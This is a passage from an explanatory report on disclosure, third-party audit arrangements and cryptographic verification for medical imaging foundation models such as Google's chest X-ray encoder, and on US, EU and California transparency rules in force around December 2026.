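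Releasing a model's weights poses a real risk to patient privacy, since Knolle and colleagues could tell almost perfectly whether certain patients had been in a model's training data. Publishing counts over hundreds of thousands of people poses little risk if the developer merges the very small groups. Privacy can also be a reason to release weights, as some users told Google that their images couldn't leave the building.

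Commercial value matters most to a company that sells embeddings by the thousand, as Microsoft plans to, because a customer with the weights could stop paying. Google gives its encoder away, but under its terms a model trained to imitate the encoder still counts as a derivative, subject to the same restrictions.

Misuse is a smaller worry here than with general assistants. Someone could use a chest X-ray encoder to infer race from an anonymous radiograph, but several open encoders already make that possible.

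Google's decisions about what to release don't follow the order of these risks. It released weights trained on private images from more than 360,000 patients but has not published the patients' racial breakdown, which would reveal much less about any individual. It still hasn't released the weights of CT Foundation, its encoder for CT scans, and gives no reason in its list of models.

### Arrangements short of release

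The MIMIC-CXR deposit is a medical example of partial access. Google kept the weights, a trusted repository checked who was requesting the data, and researchers got embeddings that are still available after the service that made them ended. Weber and colleagues used embeddings of this kind for their erasure experiment. The deposit covers only one hospital, one version and one layer.

Using the deposited embeddings also requires trusting Google, because its staff ran the encoder. Before the endpoint closed, a sceptic could have sent it a few hundred of the same radiographs and checked that the embeddings matched. A developer that makes such a deposit should invite outsiders to do this check before it retires the model.

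A secure audit environment goes further by letting the auditor run and retrain the model on a computer that the developer or a third party controls, and take away only summary results. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards that would limit leaks from such audits. Epic's arrangement for Curiosity has some of these features, since approved researchers work with its records model inside a restricted community, but Epic decides who gets in. The rules on which results can leave the environment also need care, because suppressing results for small groups would protect privacy but could hide the groups an auditor is worried about.

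The developer could instead run the audit to an outsider's specification. The outsider fixes the test images, heads, thresholds and group comparisons in advance, and the developer runs the code on checkpoints or paired models that never leave its servers. For a finished detector, the outsider can withhold the diagnoses and demographics, send only the images and calculate the error rates from the returned scores. This makes it harder for the developer to tune the results by group, but not impossible, because the developer could use an encoder that can predict sex from a radiograph to sort the test images.

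None of this proves that the audited model is the one patients get. Cryptography can help with that. The developer first publishes a commitment

c = H(w, r)

where w is the list of weights, r is a secret random number and H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight would change c, but nobody can work back from c to the weights. In a secure environment, the auditor can recompute c from the file being tested. For a deployed product, the developer can attach a zero-knowledge proof to each score. This is a calculation that convinces the recipient that the committed weights produced the score from that image, without revealing the weights.

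The same tools could prove a statement about training data, for example that 40% of the patients in a committed file are recorded as women, but not that the hospital recorded sex correctly or that the developer put all its data in the file. Proofs also take far more computation than the prediction, which is a serious obstacle for large encoders. No developer of a medical foundation model appears to offer such proofs yet. Publishing only a fingerprint of the weights would take almost no effort.

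### What the law requires in December 2026

Current law gives regulators the most information and the public the least.

In draft guidance issued in January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that makers of AI-enabled medical devices describe the demographics of their training and test data and report performance by subgroup. It also suggests putting a short summary of the model in the labelling, where purchasers would see it. FDA guidance isn't binding, and most of what a maker submits for review stays confidential.

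Purchasers of American health-record software have a stronger right to disclosure, but they are about to lose it. Since January 2025, a rule known as HTI-1 has required certified software that offers a predictive tool to show users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among them the tool's intended population, known risks, training data and performance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds the use of specific demographic data and a plain-language description for users.

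The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, then set out to repeal this. Its proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and all the AI "model card" requirements. The final rule, HTI-5, cuts only 14 criteria (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*) but still removes the model card requirements (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). It was published on 28 October, and most of it takes effect on 27 December and the rest on 1 January 2027 (ONC, 2026). The model card requirements therefore formally remain in force in early December.

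The European Union's AI Act contains the most demanding requirements on data. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and to examine the data for possible biases. Regulators can demand the technical documentation, and purchasers get instructions that should cover performance for specific groups where appropriate. These requirements do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2027, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to allow a delay until August 2028.

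The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which include publishing a summary of the training content, began to apply in August 2025. But a chest X-ray encoder that returns only embeddings is unlikely to count as general-purpose.

California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI publicly available to Californians must post a summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners and whether the data contain personal information. The law doesn't require counts by age, sex or race. It probably covers a public assistant that writes text, but probably not an encoder.

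| | To regulators | To purchasers or users | To the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | Data demographics and subgroup results (recommended) | Summary in the labelling (recommended) | Short summaries of cleared devices |
| HTI-1 source attributes | | 31 items, until HTI-5 takes effect | |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation, from 2027 or 2028 | Instructions for use, from the same date | |
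| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation on request | Information for companies that build on the model | Summary of training content |
| California AB 2013 | | | Summary of training datasets |

None of these rules clearly requires Google to publish the racial mix of the Illinois patients. Google's encoder makes no diagnosis on its own, so the company that adds a head and sells the result would submit it to the FDA. That company can describe the patients whose data it used for the head, but all it knows about pretraining is what Google has published. Google's terms prohibit uses that would make Google the manufacturer, and its FAQ makes commercial users responsible for ensuring the base models meet their anti-bias requirements.
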